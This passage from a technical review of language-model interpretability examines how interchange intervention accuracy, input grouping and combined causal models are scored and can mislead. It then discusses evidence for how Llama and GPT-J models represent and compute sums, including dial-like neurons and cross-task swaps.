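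The scores alone don't establish Pîslar and colleagues' conclusion that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, though it may be true. Suppose 88% of P's effect passes through the subspace on every input, the rest takes another route, and the network rounds its answer to the nearest whole number. A swap that should raise P by 4 would raise the total by 3.52, which correctly rounds to 4. A swap that should raise P by 5 would raise the total by 4.4, which rounds to 4 instead of 5. Swaps would work only when the two values of P differed by at most 4, giving an IIA of 55%, even though the network treated every input the same way.

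### How the test changes the score

The choice of interventions can change a score considerably even when the network and its summary stay the same. Asiaee tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller versions of the network, with units removed from one hidden layer. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit in that layer with a fixed probability. One version kept the 256 units, out of 512, whose activations varied most. It agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. For a version that kept 256 random units, the figures were 95.4% and 52.1%.

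The choice of interventions also determines which explanations a test can distinguish. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies an input of 0 or 1 into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that only A matters, another is that only B matters, and a third is that both do. All three correctly predict the network's output when there is no intervention. When the base input is 0, copying a 1 into A alone makes the network output 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. The same swap on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. A preference for the shortest explanation would have favoured one of these two wrong ones.

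Another choice is whether to include inputs that the network gets wrong. The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues and *Bucketing the Good Apples* both leave them out, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation. Suppose a network answers 71% of inputs correctly and follows the proposed algorithm perfectly on those. If a swap fails whenever the network gets either of the two inputs wrong, its IIA is 50% over all inputs and 100% over the correctly answered ones. The 100% supports a claim about how the network reaches right answers, but not about what it does when it is wrong. The effect is small when the network is nearly perfect. GPT-2 Small was right 99.7% of the time in the logic task, so under the same assumption, leaving out its mistakes would change the score by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

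IIA also doesn't measure how strongly the network favours its top answer. Asiaee compared IIA with a score based on all the output probabilities. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the top answers agreed 67.4% of the time, but the score based on probabilities was 57.8%. When the chance was 20% or less, the test detected no difference between the two measures.

Comparing probabilities is natural when the high-level model is a small network. A handwritten algorithm usually gives one answer, so the researcher would have to decide what probabilities to assign to its possible answers. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 70% might be following the algorithm with some uncertainty or combining it with something else.

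### Joining separately tested variables

A high-level model with several variables can be less accurate than tests of its individual variables suggest. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested each intermediate variable in a separate high-level model, which computed everything else directly from the input. Good results for every variable support each of these small models, but not necessarily the large model that combines them.

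One reason is that the variables may work on different inputs. Suppose the hypotheses for two variables each hold on 71% of inputs, and swapping both variables from the same source works only if both hypotheses hold on both inputs. The score for joint swaps then depends on how far the two sets overlap:

| How the two sets overlap | Inputs in both sets | IIA for joint swaps |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 71% | 50% |
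| As expected by chance | 50% | 25% |
| As little as possible | 42% | 18% |

Each variable would score 50% by itself in all three cases.

Perfect individual scores don't guarantee a good joint score, because some errors appear only when several parts change together, as in the example of the network with five redundant copies. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any number of variables for this reason.

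The combined model also includes hypotheses about how its variables affect each other. One might be that the relation between two nouns affects the answer only through the relation between two longer phrases. Separate swaps can show that each relation affects the answer without showing that one works through the other. *Bucketing the Good Apples* mostly studies models with one variable and warns that interactions and accumulated errors may make it harder to find large sets of inputs on which a model with more variables works.

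Errors can also add up over successive levels of simplification. Suppose a medium-sized model disagrees with the network on 10% of interventions, and a short summary disagrees with the medium-sized model on 10%. The summary then disagrees with the network on at most 20%, as long as both tests use matching interventions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) argues that, under any measure of error, the error of two combined steps should never exceed the sum of their separate errors. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for its own measure, also provided that the interventions correspond across levels.

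The sum can mislead if the levels use different scales. Beckers and colleagues consider a simplified network that approximates the real one to within α and has an exact high-level summary. The summary's error on the real network can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches any difference between the two networks. If the activations are off by 0.1 and τ multiplies them by 10, the high-level variable is off by 1.

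### Certifying the score

A score measured on a sample may differ from the score over all the interventions it is supposed to represent. Asiaee proposes certified interventional fidelity, which puts guaranteed limits on this difference. A researcher using it first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how often each should occur, and how to score each test between 0 and 1. The true score is the average over that distribution of inputs and interventions.

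If the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance and draws each test independently from the stated distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 tests, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 tests. Independence matters here. The million pairs that can be formed from 1,000 inputs don't count as a million independent tests, because each input appears in about 2,000 of them.

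This guarantee doesn't hold if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. For that case, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true score. A simple version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 5,000 tests, its margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 points if the researcher had committed to 5,000 tests in advance.

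In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true score after each test. The method discards a value if the gambler's money from betting against it grows twentyfold, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening for the correct value. This narrows the interval quickly when the results vary little. For the digit network that kept the 256 most variable units, with a 10% chance of swapping each unit, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify a score of at least 90%, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. With a 50% chance of swapping, none of the networks with units removed could be certified at 90%.

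The method also lets researchers search for failures by testing the interventions they suspect will fail more often, then giving those results less weight so that the average still describes the original distribution. In Asiaee's experiments, this search didn't clearly reduce the number of tests needed. To show that a poor summary scored below 70%, a search guided by past failures needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling, although the guided search needed fewer tests in three of five runs. To certify a good summary at 90%, the guided search needed 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

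Choosing the best of many sites requires a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of sites. With 100 sites and 1,000 tests at each, this increases the margin for a fixed number of tests from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

Asiaee claims only to estimate the score reliably, not to establish that the explanation captures the right causal structure. A score of 50% could come from partial coverage, two groups or scattered failures, and more tests would narrow the interval around it without showing which of these the researcher had found. The trivial model could receive a certificate close to 100% on any network that solves the task.

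## Splitting the inputs and combining partial models

A middling IIA may mean that a high-level model is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues address this by giving each group of inputs its own high-level model and joining these into one larger model. *Bucketing the Good Apples* instead keeps a single high-level model, finds groups of inputs on which that model works almost perfectly, and looks for what those inputs have in common.

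### A model in pieces

A combined causal model divides the inputs among several high-level models of the same task. On each input, only the variables of the assigned model are active, and all the others take a null value. For the sum of X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, Pîslar and colleagues give this example:

| Inputs | Intermediate variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X is 1 to 3 | P = X + Y | P + Z |
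| X is 4 to 6 | Q = Y + Z | X + Q |
| X is 7 to 10 | S = X + Y + Z | S |

For the input (2, 5, 8), P is 7, Q and S are null, and the output is 7 + 8 = 15. For (5, 2, 8), Q is 10 and the output is 5 + 10 = 15.

The last row is the trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it handles in some other way:

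strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

In the example, 40% of the inputs go to the trivial model, so the strength is 60%.

There is a trade-off between strength and IIA. For a network that always adds correctly, assigning every input to the trivial model guarantees an IIA of 100% but gives a strength of 0. Assigning them all to the two-step model gives a strength of 100% but does not guarantee a high IIA. A researcher can therefore set a minimum IIA and look for the assignment with the greatest strength that meets it.

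Strength counts inputs, regardless of how much the summary specifies about each one. A model whose only variable is X implies only that the network still holds X separately, yet it gets as much strength as a model that specifies the order of addition.

To assign the inputs, Pîslar and colleagues first test each candidate model on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. A group's IIA is the average score of its pairs. The assignment then works as follows:

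1. For each candidate model, rank the unassigned inputs by their total score with all the others.
2. Go down the ranking and add each input to the model's group, unless it would push the group's IIA below the minimum.
3. Keep the largest group that any model achieved, and assign its inputs to that model.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no model can take any more, then give the rest to the trivial model.

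They illustrate this with eight inputs, two candidate models and a minimum IIA of 40%. The better candidate has an IIA of 29% over all eight inputs, but the procedure finds five inputs on which that candidate reaches 45%. The other candidate fails every swap among the remaining three, so the procedure assigns these to the trivial model, and the strength is 62%. The procedure doesn't try every possible group, so a stronger assignment may exist.

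### Addition and Boolean logic in GPT-2

Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7 of the GPT-2 Small model that they had trained to add three numbers, a middle layer where every variable except the total had only a partial score. When the minimum IIA was set at 90% or higher, combined models covered more of the 1,000 inputs than their member models did alone. For example, the model for X + Y covered more when joined with the model for X or the model for Y. Combining all the models gave the strongest summary. When the minimum was lowered to 80%, combining no longer helped.

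The gain doesn't confirm that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, because combining models can increase strength even if a network processes every input the same way. Suppose again that each subspace carries 88% of its variable's effect, so swaps work only when the two values differ by at most 4. The model for X then works perfectly on the 500 inputs where X is 1 to 5. Among the other 500, the model for X + Y works perfectly on the 250 where the sum is 11 to 15. Neither model can cover more than half the inputs alone, but together they cover 75%.

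A researcher could recognise this situation because the groups would consist of neighbouring values and the outputs of failed swaps would differ from the predicted answer by only 1 or 2.

The Boolean task has 64 inputs. Each is a statement such as "not (not X and Y)", with "and" or "or" in the middle and an optional "not" in three places. The network must output whether the statement is true. It could evaluate the bracket and then apply the outer "not", or it could first move the outer "not" inside, which turns the example into "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues tested variables from both methods at layer 10. With a minimum IIA of 100%, single models covered about half the inputs or less, while combinations of two covered 75% to 88%.

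These figures need a baseline, which a subspace that does nothing can provide. Take the variable "X after its own 'not'". It is true for 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping it among those 32 should have no effect, so an idle subspace forms a perfect group of 50%. An idle subspace for a second variable can cover half of what remains:

| | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Value of X, with X after its own "not" | at most 50% | 75% |
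| Presence of the "not" before X, with X after both "not"s | below 50% | 88% |
| Subspaces with no effect | 50% | 75% |

The first combination does no better than two idle subspaces would, but the 88% result does. The real subspaces also can't be completely idle, because each model covered all 64 inputs at a minimum IIA of 80%, while idle subspaces for these variables would score about 75% overall. Still, much of the apparent coverage at 100% could come from swaps that should change nothing.

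The combined model also doesn't predict what should happen when a swap crosses groups, such as when P moves from an input where it is active to one where it is null. Each model is scored only on swaps within its own group. If the groups contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, these swaps cover only 31% of all pairs, so a high score can be reached without testing the boundaries between the groups.

### Finding groups in a graph of successful swaps

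*Bucketing the Good Apples* uses a similar graph, which it calls an interchangeability graph, for a different purpose. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. In the cliques from the first BERT experiments, every pair of inputs had to be joined.

The bucketing method relaxes that rule and requires only 98% of the pairs in a group to be joined. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 pairs may be unjoined. Finding the largest such group is too slow in general, so the method starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines, grows a group around it one input at a time, and keeps the largest group. It then removes the inputs in that group and searches again. Any inputs that remain at the end go into a leftover group.

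Finally, the researchers train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The classifier can use properties a person would recognise, such as which name a question mentions, or features from a sparse autoencoder. If it predicts accurately on unseen inputs, the groups reflect a pattern that extends beyond the particular pairs on which interchange interventions succeeded.

The logic task "(A and B) or C" shows how a group can reveal a missing variable. At the site that scored 78% as the carrier of the final answer, bucketing split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, a site that carries only C can pass. When it is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap within the group should change it, and these swaps provide no evidence about the site.

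The researchers therefore added the variable "A and B" to the high-level model. Using DAS, they found one site that carried it almost perfectly and an earlier site that carried it only partly. Bucketing the inputs at the earlier site split them by the value of A. In two rounds, they had gone from a model with only a final answer to one that combines A and B first and then adds C.

They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)", but they report searching only for the variables of the first formula. A rotation can sometimes fit several algorithms to one network, so a failed search for "A or C" would have strengthened the conclusion.

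### Cities, languages and positions

The same method gives a less convincing result for the language spoken in a city. The Llama-3.1-8B subspace from the previous section worked well only within the groups of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities. The paper concludes that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

A subspace with no effect would give much the same results, since it would also pass every swap between cities that share a language. Only about 10% of all pairs worked in both directions. If 25% of the cities were English-speaking and 20% Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two groups alone would make up about 10% of all pairs. The classifier assigned new cities to the right group 90% of the time, but it could do so by recognising each city's language. Its accuracy doesn't show that the trained subspace carries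 that information to the answer. Swaps between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city would test directly whether it does.

Bucketing works better on entity binding, the task of tracking which things in a text belong together. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who had filled one of the containers. Their high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Copying this variable's value from a run where the question is about the second statement should make the network name the second person in the base text.

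Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of question pairs. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the leftover group mostly of questions about the fourth to ninth. This split is consistent with the 24% figure, because 22% of pairs would pass if swaps always worked among the four outer positions and otherwise only when both questions concerned the same position.

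The classifiers then selected from inputs that had not been used to form the groups. One classifier used only the position of the statement. Among the inputs it assigned to the main group, IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs worked in both directions. A classifier based on autoencoder features reached 98% and 97%. An idle site would score only about 25% in a group with four equally common positions, so these results can't come mainly from swaps that should do nothing. But a classifier can raise its score by accepting fewer inputs, so a comparison of the two should include how many each accepts.

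### Three mechanisms at once

Bucketing shows which inputs the position model fails on, but not what the network does on those inputs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already studied this task in *Mixing Mechanisms* and proposed that language models combine three ways of finding the answer. The positional mechanism retrieves the answer by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to retrieve the item paired with it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

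The reflexive mechanism is useful because a language model processes text from left to right. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea", so nothing stored at "Tim" can record the connection. When it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer back to "Tim" and later use that pointer to answer who loves tea.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs for which the mechanisms predict different answers. In one base text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. After copying the state at the last token, the answer shows what the state carried:

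| What the swap carries | New answer |
|---|---|
| The second position in the list | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied state might contain the source's answer instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the source so that its answer was a word missing from the base text, such as "cod". If the state contained the answer, the network should output "cod". If it contained a pointer, the network would have no "cod" in the base text to retrieve. At the layer they studied, the network didn't output the missing word. One layer later it did, which suggests that the answer had replaced the pointer by then.

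With 20 groups of items in the text, the positional mechanism controlled the answer of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct almost completely at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from the lexical or reflexive mechanism, or from a position close to the right one. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

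Their high-level model adds the three effects together. Let p, l and r be the places in the list to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score of the answer at place i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × 1[i = l] + w_ref(r) × 1[i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p whose width σ(p) depends on the position. The other two mechanisms each favour exactly one answer. The weights w set how much each mechanism counts, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

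This model combines all three mechanisms on every input instead of assigning each input to one of them, and it predicts the result of a swap between any two positions. To fit it, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r and averaged the network's probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing.

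They measured agreement with Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the averages for three types of question about musicians, genres and instruments:

| High-level model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
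| Equal probability for every answer | 0.50 |
| Position only, with no spread | 0.44 |

The paper compares the full model with the one in the last row, which represents the earlier view that networks use position alone. This position-only model puts all its probability on one answer, so it does worse than guessing whenever the network spreads its probability over neighbouring positions. Allowing for the spread raises the score to 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95.

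The model has only 44 adjustable numbers to describe 8,000 combinations, so its good fit doesn't come from having a separate piece for every case. But the averages hide differences between individual texts, and the held-out combinations come from the same task as the others. The balance between the mechanisms also shifts in longer texts. The lexical mechanism weakened as the researchers added filler sentences between the items, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, so weights fitted on short lists would not describe long ones as well.

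### When a mixture adds little

A high similarity score can also make a mixture look more informative than it is. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applies this approach to the choice between "he", "she" and "they". For example, a text might use "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer. To refer to the technician again, a model could use the pronoun the text gave the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the one it associates with technicians. Across ten models, a mixture of these three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the network's probabilities. The paper describes this as explaining 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour.

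Similarity isn't a percentage of behaviour explained, and a poor summary can score high, especially when there are only three possible answers. If a network gave the pronouns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a summary that always gave each one a third would score 0.92. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most recent pronoun alone scored 0.966, compared with 0.970 for all three mechanisms together.

Removing the mechanism that uses the technician's stated pronoun raised one model's score from 0.953 to 0.975. The full mixture could have matched that score by giving this mechanism no weight, so the fitting procedure may not have found the best weights. The paper reports no separate test inputs for the mixture and acknowledges that some other single mechanism might explain the behaviour equally well.

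### Testing the groups on new inputs

Both repairs choose groups because swaps within them succeed, so a high IIA on those same swaps is expected. Asiaee's suggested correction for choosing the best of many sites helps little here, because 1,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups and the corrected margin for 1,000 tests would be 59 percentage points. Researchers need far fewer tests if they first settle on a rule for assigning inputs to groups and then test it on new inputs. They need no such correction if they test only one rule.

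Pîslar and colleagues report no such test. It would be difficult on the Boolean task, which has only 64 inputs and therefore 4,096 ordered pairs, the same as the number of examples DAS trained on. The entity-binding experiment comes closest, since its rule uses only the position of a statement and the researchers tested it on unseen texts.

The number of groups also needs a limit. Otherwise, a researcher could put each of 1,000 inputs in its own group. Swapping an input with itself never changes anything, so every group would pass and the strength would be 100%, but the summary would predict nothing about swaps between different inputs. Even with 500 groups of two, only 500 of the 499,500 pairs of different inputs would lie within a group. The bucketing experiments on logic and language allowed groups as small as two, so the size of the groups matters as much as their scores.

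Another safeguard is to form the groups without looking at whether the explanation succeeds. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for circuits. They first showed why groups are needed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit for addition, one for entity binding and one for an equal mixture of the two tasks, each with 5% of the network's connections. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network's preference for the right answer:

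| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for the mixture scores well on both tasks, although each separate circuit barely works on the other task. A good score for one explanation therefore doesn't imply that the network handles all the inputs in the same way. The researchers also compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Just one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

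Rai and colleagues then grouped inputs by which connections mattered most for each one and found a circuit for each group. As a control, they also split the inputs at random. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the groups mostly separated the two variants. The groups' circuits worked on clearly different inputs in four of these pairs and showed a weaker difference in a fifth, but random splits also produced a visible difference in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so without the control, a researcher could easily have read meaning into an arbitrary split.

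Dividing the inputs is likely to work best when a network switches between a few methods. Overlapping heuristics are harder to separate this way because several of them act on the same input. If a network has twelve heuristics and each can be active or inactive, a partition may need a separate piece for every combination, up to 4,096. A weighted sum needs only twelve terms if the heuristics' effects simply add up.

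## Testing summaries of many heuristics on arithmetic in Llama models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes arithmetic in Llama3-8B to thousands of neurons that each follow a simple rule. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports a single variable for the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the same family. Both accounts can be true, because many rules could together produce the sum.

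### Thousands of neurons with simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it answered correctly. They used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. Only a few attention heads mattered (six for addition). These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

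Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) preserved most of the model's performance, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation. Many of them respond to a pattern that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits (the network's raw scores for possible next tokens) of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the two numbers are equal. The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits several of these patterns, and each matching neuron adds a little to the logit of 158.

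To count these neurons, the researchers compared each one with a list of rules. For each rule, they took all the prompts that fit it and the same number of prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they labelled the neuron with that rule. For rules about results, they also considered which answers the neuron makes more likely. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

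A label is stronger evidence when its rule covers few prompts. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. A 60% match with a rule that covers only 1% of prompts is much less likely to happen by chance. A neuron also has many chances to match some rule by accident, since the rules about remainders alone cover 83 combinations of divisor and remainder.

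Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels matter. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons with a given rule to zero. Accuracy, which averaged 95% beforehand, fell by 29 points on prompts that fit the rule and by less on other prompts. In the second, for each prompt, they removed neurons whose rules fit it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

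### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means

Nikankin and colleagues also report that their circuit for arithmetic has an average faithfulness of 0.96, which is easy to mistake for an IIA of 96%. They measured it by letting the circuit run normally while they replaced the activations of every other component with averages over arithmetic prompts. The score is

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. It is 1 for the full network M, because the test includes only prompts that the network answers correctly. NL(c) is the value when only the circuit c runs normally, and NL(∅) is the value when averages replace the outputs of every component. The circuit that scored 0.96 still contained all the MLP neurons.

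Suppose that on one prompt NL(∅) is 0.5 and NL(c) is 0.98. Faithfulness is then 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96, but the right answer no longer has the highest logit, so the circuit gets the prompt wrong.

A bigger difference from IIA is that faithfulness involves no high-level model, so it doesn't test whether copying a value from a second input changes the answer as such a model predicts. A network that looked up its answers in a table could have an equally faithful circuit. The faithfulness score is evidence about which parts of the network are enough to produce the answer, so the evidence for heuristics comes from the labels and the knockouts.

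### One sum for four tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* compares plain addition with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. The proposed high-level model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle at the token that names the month, so it could plausibly have moved six steps around that circle instead of computing 14.

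The researchers ran DAS separately for each task. They looked for the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February) at the last token. For plain addition, the first two variables are the two numbers being added. The scores below for the inputs come from just before the MLP in layer 18, and those for the answer come from just after that layer.

| Task | Starting point | Offset | Answer |
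|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The offset reaches the last position around layer 15. The starting month is easiest to swap just before the layer 18 MLP, and its IIA drops by about 80 points just after it. The answer becomes available at the same place, which suggests that this MLP does much of the combining. In plain addition, the two inputs are harder to swap separately, perhaps because the network has already partly mixed them.

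The high scores for the answer are weaker evidence than they seem, because the trivial model predicts the same results. So we can't determine from the 85.2% IIA on the months task whether the state holds 14, 2 or "February".

### Copying a sum from one task to another

The researchers could separate these possibilities by copying the state from a months question into an addition prompt. They copied the directions that DAS had found for the answer in either task. The possible contents of the state lead to different predictions for "six months after August":

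| What the state holds | Expected answer in the addition prompt |
|---|---|
| The month itself | A month, or no change |
| The month's position in the year | 2 |
| The sum before conversion | 14 |

The network gave the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have March as their answer but produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the state must contain more than the month.

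The reverse swap also worked. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into a months question tended to produce February, with a success rate close to the model's normal accuracy on such questions. At layer 18, the success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

These swaps are better evidence for a sum variable than the high IIA for the answer, partly because the trivial model doesn't predict them. Also, each DAS search trained on pairs from a single task, so no training example rewarded a subspace for turning a question about August into the number 14.

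The swaps also worked for many questions that Llama got wrong. When it wrongly answered a months question, such as "twenty months after October", copying the state into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the mistake probably came later, when the network converted the sum to a month.

The weekday results are messier. Numbering Monday as 1 gave predictions that were consistently 4 too low, so the researchers changed the numbering to start at 5. They chose this shift after seeing the swaps from weekdays into addition, which makes those swaps weaker evidence. But the same shift then predicted the swaps from addition into weekdays reasonably well. The researchers say they don't understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

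In plain addition, Llama writes the whole answer as a single token, so a variable for the sum is hard to distinguish from preparation to write that token. *Beyond the Readout* addresses this problem in Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. The researchers found 22 directions that control the answer and split them into nine that largely determine the current digit and 13 that the output layer can't use to choose it. They then set the nine to their values for one number, such as 52, and the 13 to their values for another with the same first digit, such as 57. The model still wrote the shared first digit, and its most likely next digit was the second number's (7 in this example) in 77.6% of cases. Those 13 directions therefore carry information about the number that the model doesn't need until later.

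### Adding numbers on dials

The IIA and the cross-task swaps don't explain how a network might compute a sum. It might do so in a way that resembles turning a dial. On a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart, 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the mark for 4, which is the last digit of 8 + 6. On a second dial with 100 marks, the same addition gives 50.4 degrees, the mark for 14.

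Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models add in this way. They describe a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T is the number of marks on one dial. To test this description in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the activations for the first number with activations predicted from the nine quantities. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 for the real activations and up to 6.13 for an approximation based on principal components.

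They also found that the same kind of description fits the sum at GPT-J's last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this representation, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. A network that stores cosines and sines needs multiplication to add two angles, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the network uses identities like this one but couldn't isolate the step. Their evidence for the sum was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they suggest a model may combine this method with others.

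### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

*Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, whose output lies largely in the subspace that DAS found for the sum. The researchers set the threshold for this by eye. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow on a shared dial, and the arrow points roughly at the right mark. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the arrow on the dial with five marks points towards 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

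A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. On questions about hours, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. Multiplying them could produce terms such as cos α cos β. But in plain addition, both factors respond to both numbers, so the link with the trigonometric identity is only suggestive.

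The researchers measured accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and again with all the other neurons in the same MLP set to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
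| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

These neurons clearly matter, but every other layer was still running normally, so the 86% doesn't mean that 28 neurons can add by themselves. Accuracy also stayed above chance without them, so other parts of the network must help. Keeping only the 28 caused new errors in plain addition, mostly when both numbers were large, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

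The dials also help explain why some swaps gave 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every dial. The network must use something else to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that the network never needs to represent the hundreds place in questions about months, because the sums are small.

Changing the dials directly gave weaker control. The researchers set them to 6 in questions about months, which should make the answer June. This worked well on average but failed for some questions, and the researchers had to make the signals ten times as strong as usual. Other models may rely on such dials much less. According to *Beyond the Readout*, the directions that best match dials recover 84% of the full swap's effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

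### When one variable can stand for many neurons

The sum, like P in the adding network, is a fair summary of many neurons if the rest of the network responds only to its value. The cross-task swaps support this for Llama. After the swap, the later layers often responded to a state from "six months after August" as if it came from 6 + 8, although the two prompts share almost no words.

A stricter test would copy the state from 5 + 9 into 6 + 8. Both sums are 14, so the swap should not change the probability of any answer, including the wrong ones. If it made 13 more likely, for example, information about the original numbers would still be affecting the answer.

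The summary also has a limited range. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses addition prompts with numbers from 1 to 100, while Nikankin and colleagues use numbers up to 300. "Llama adds the numbers" also predicts its answers about months poorly. Llama is right every time when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the answer goes past December.

A successful swap of the sum doesn't show how the network computed it. The swap overwrites the sum at the end of layer 18, so the way the network reached the old value no longer matters. The result would be the same whether the network used dials, a lookup table or a bag of rules. To distinguish these, researchers have to intervene on the parts that produce the sum. For plain addition, DAS swaps of the individual inputs succeeded only 62–64% of the time, so the evidence for the high-level model is much weaker before the sum than after it.

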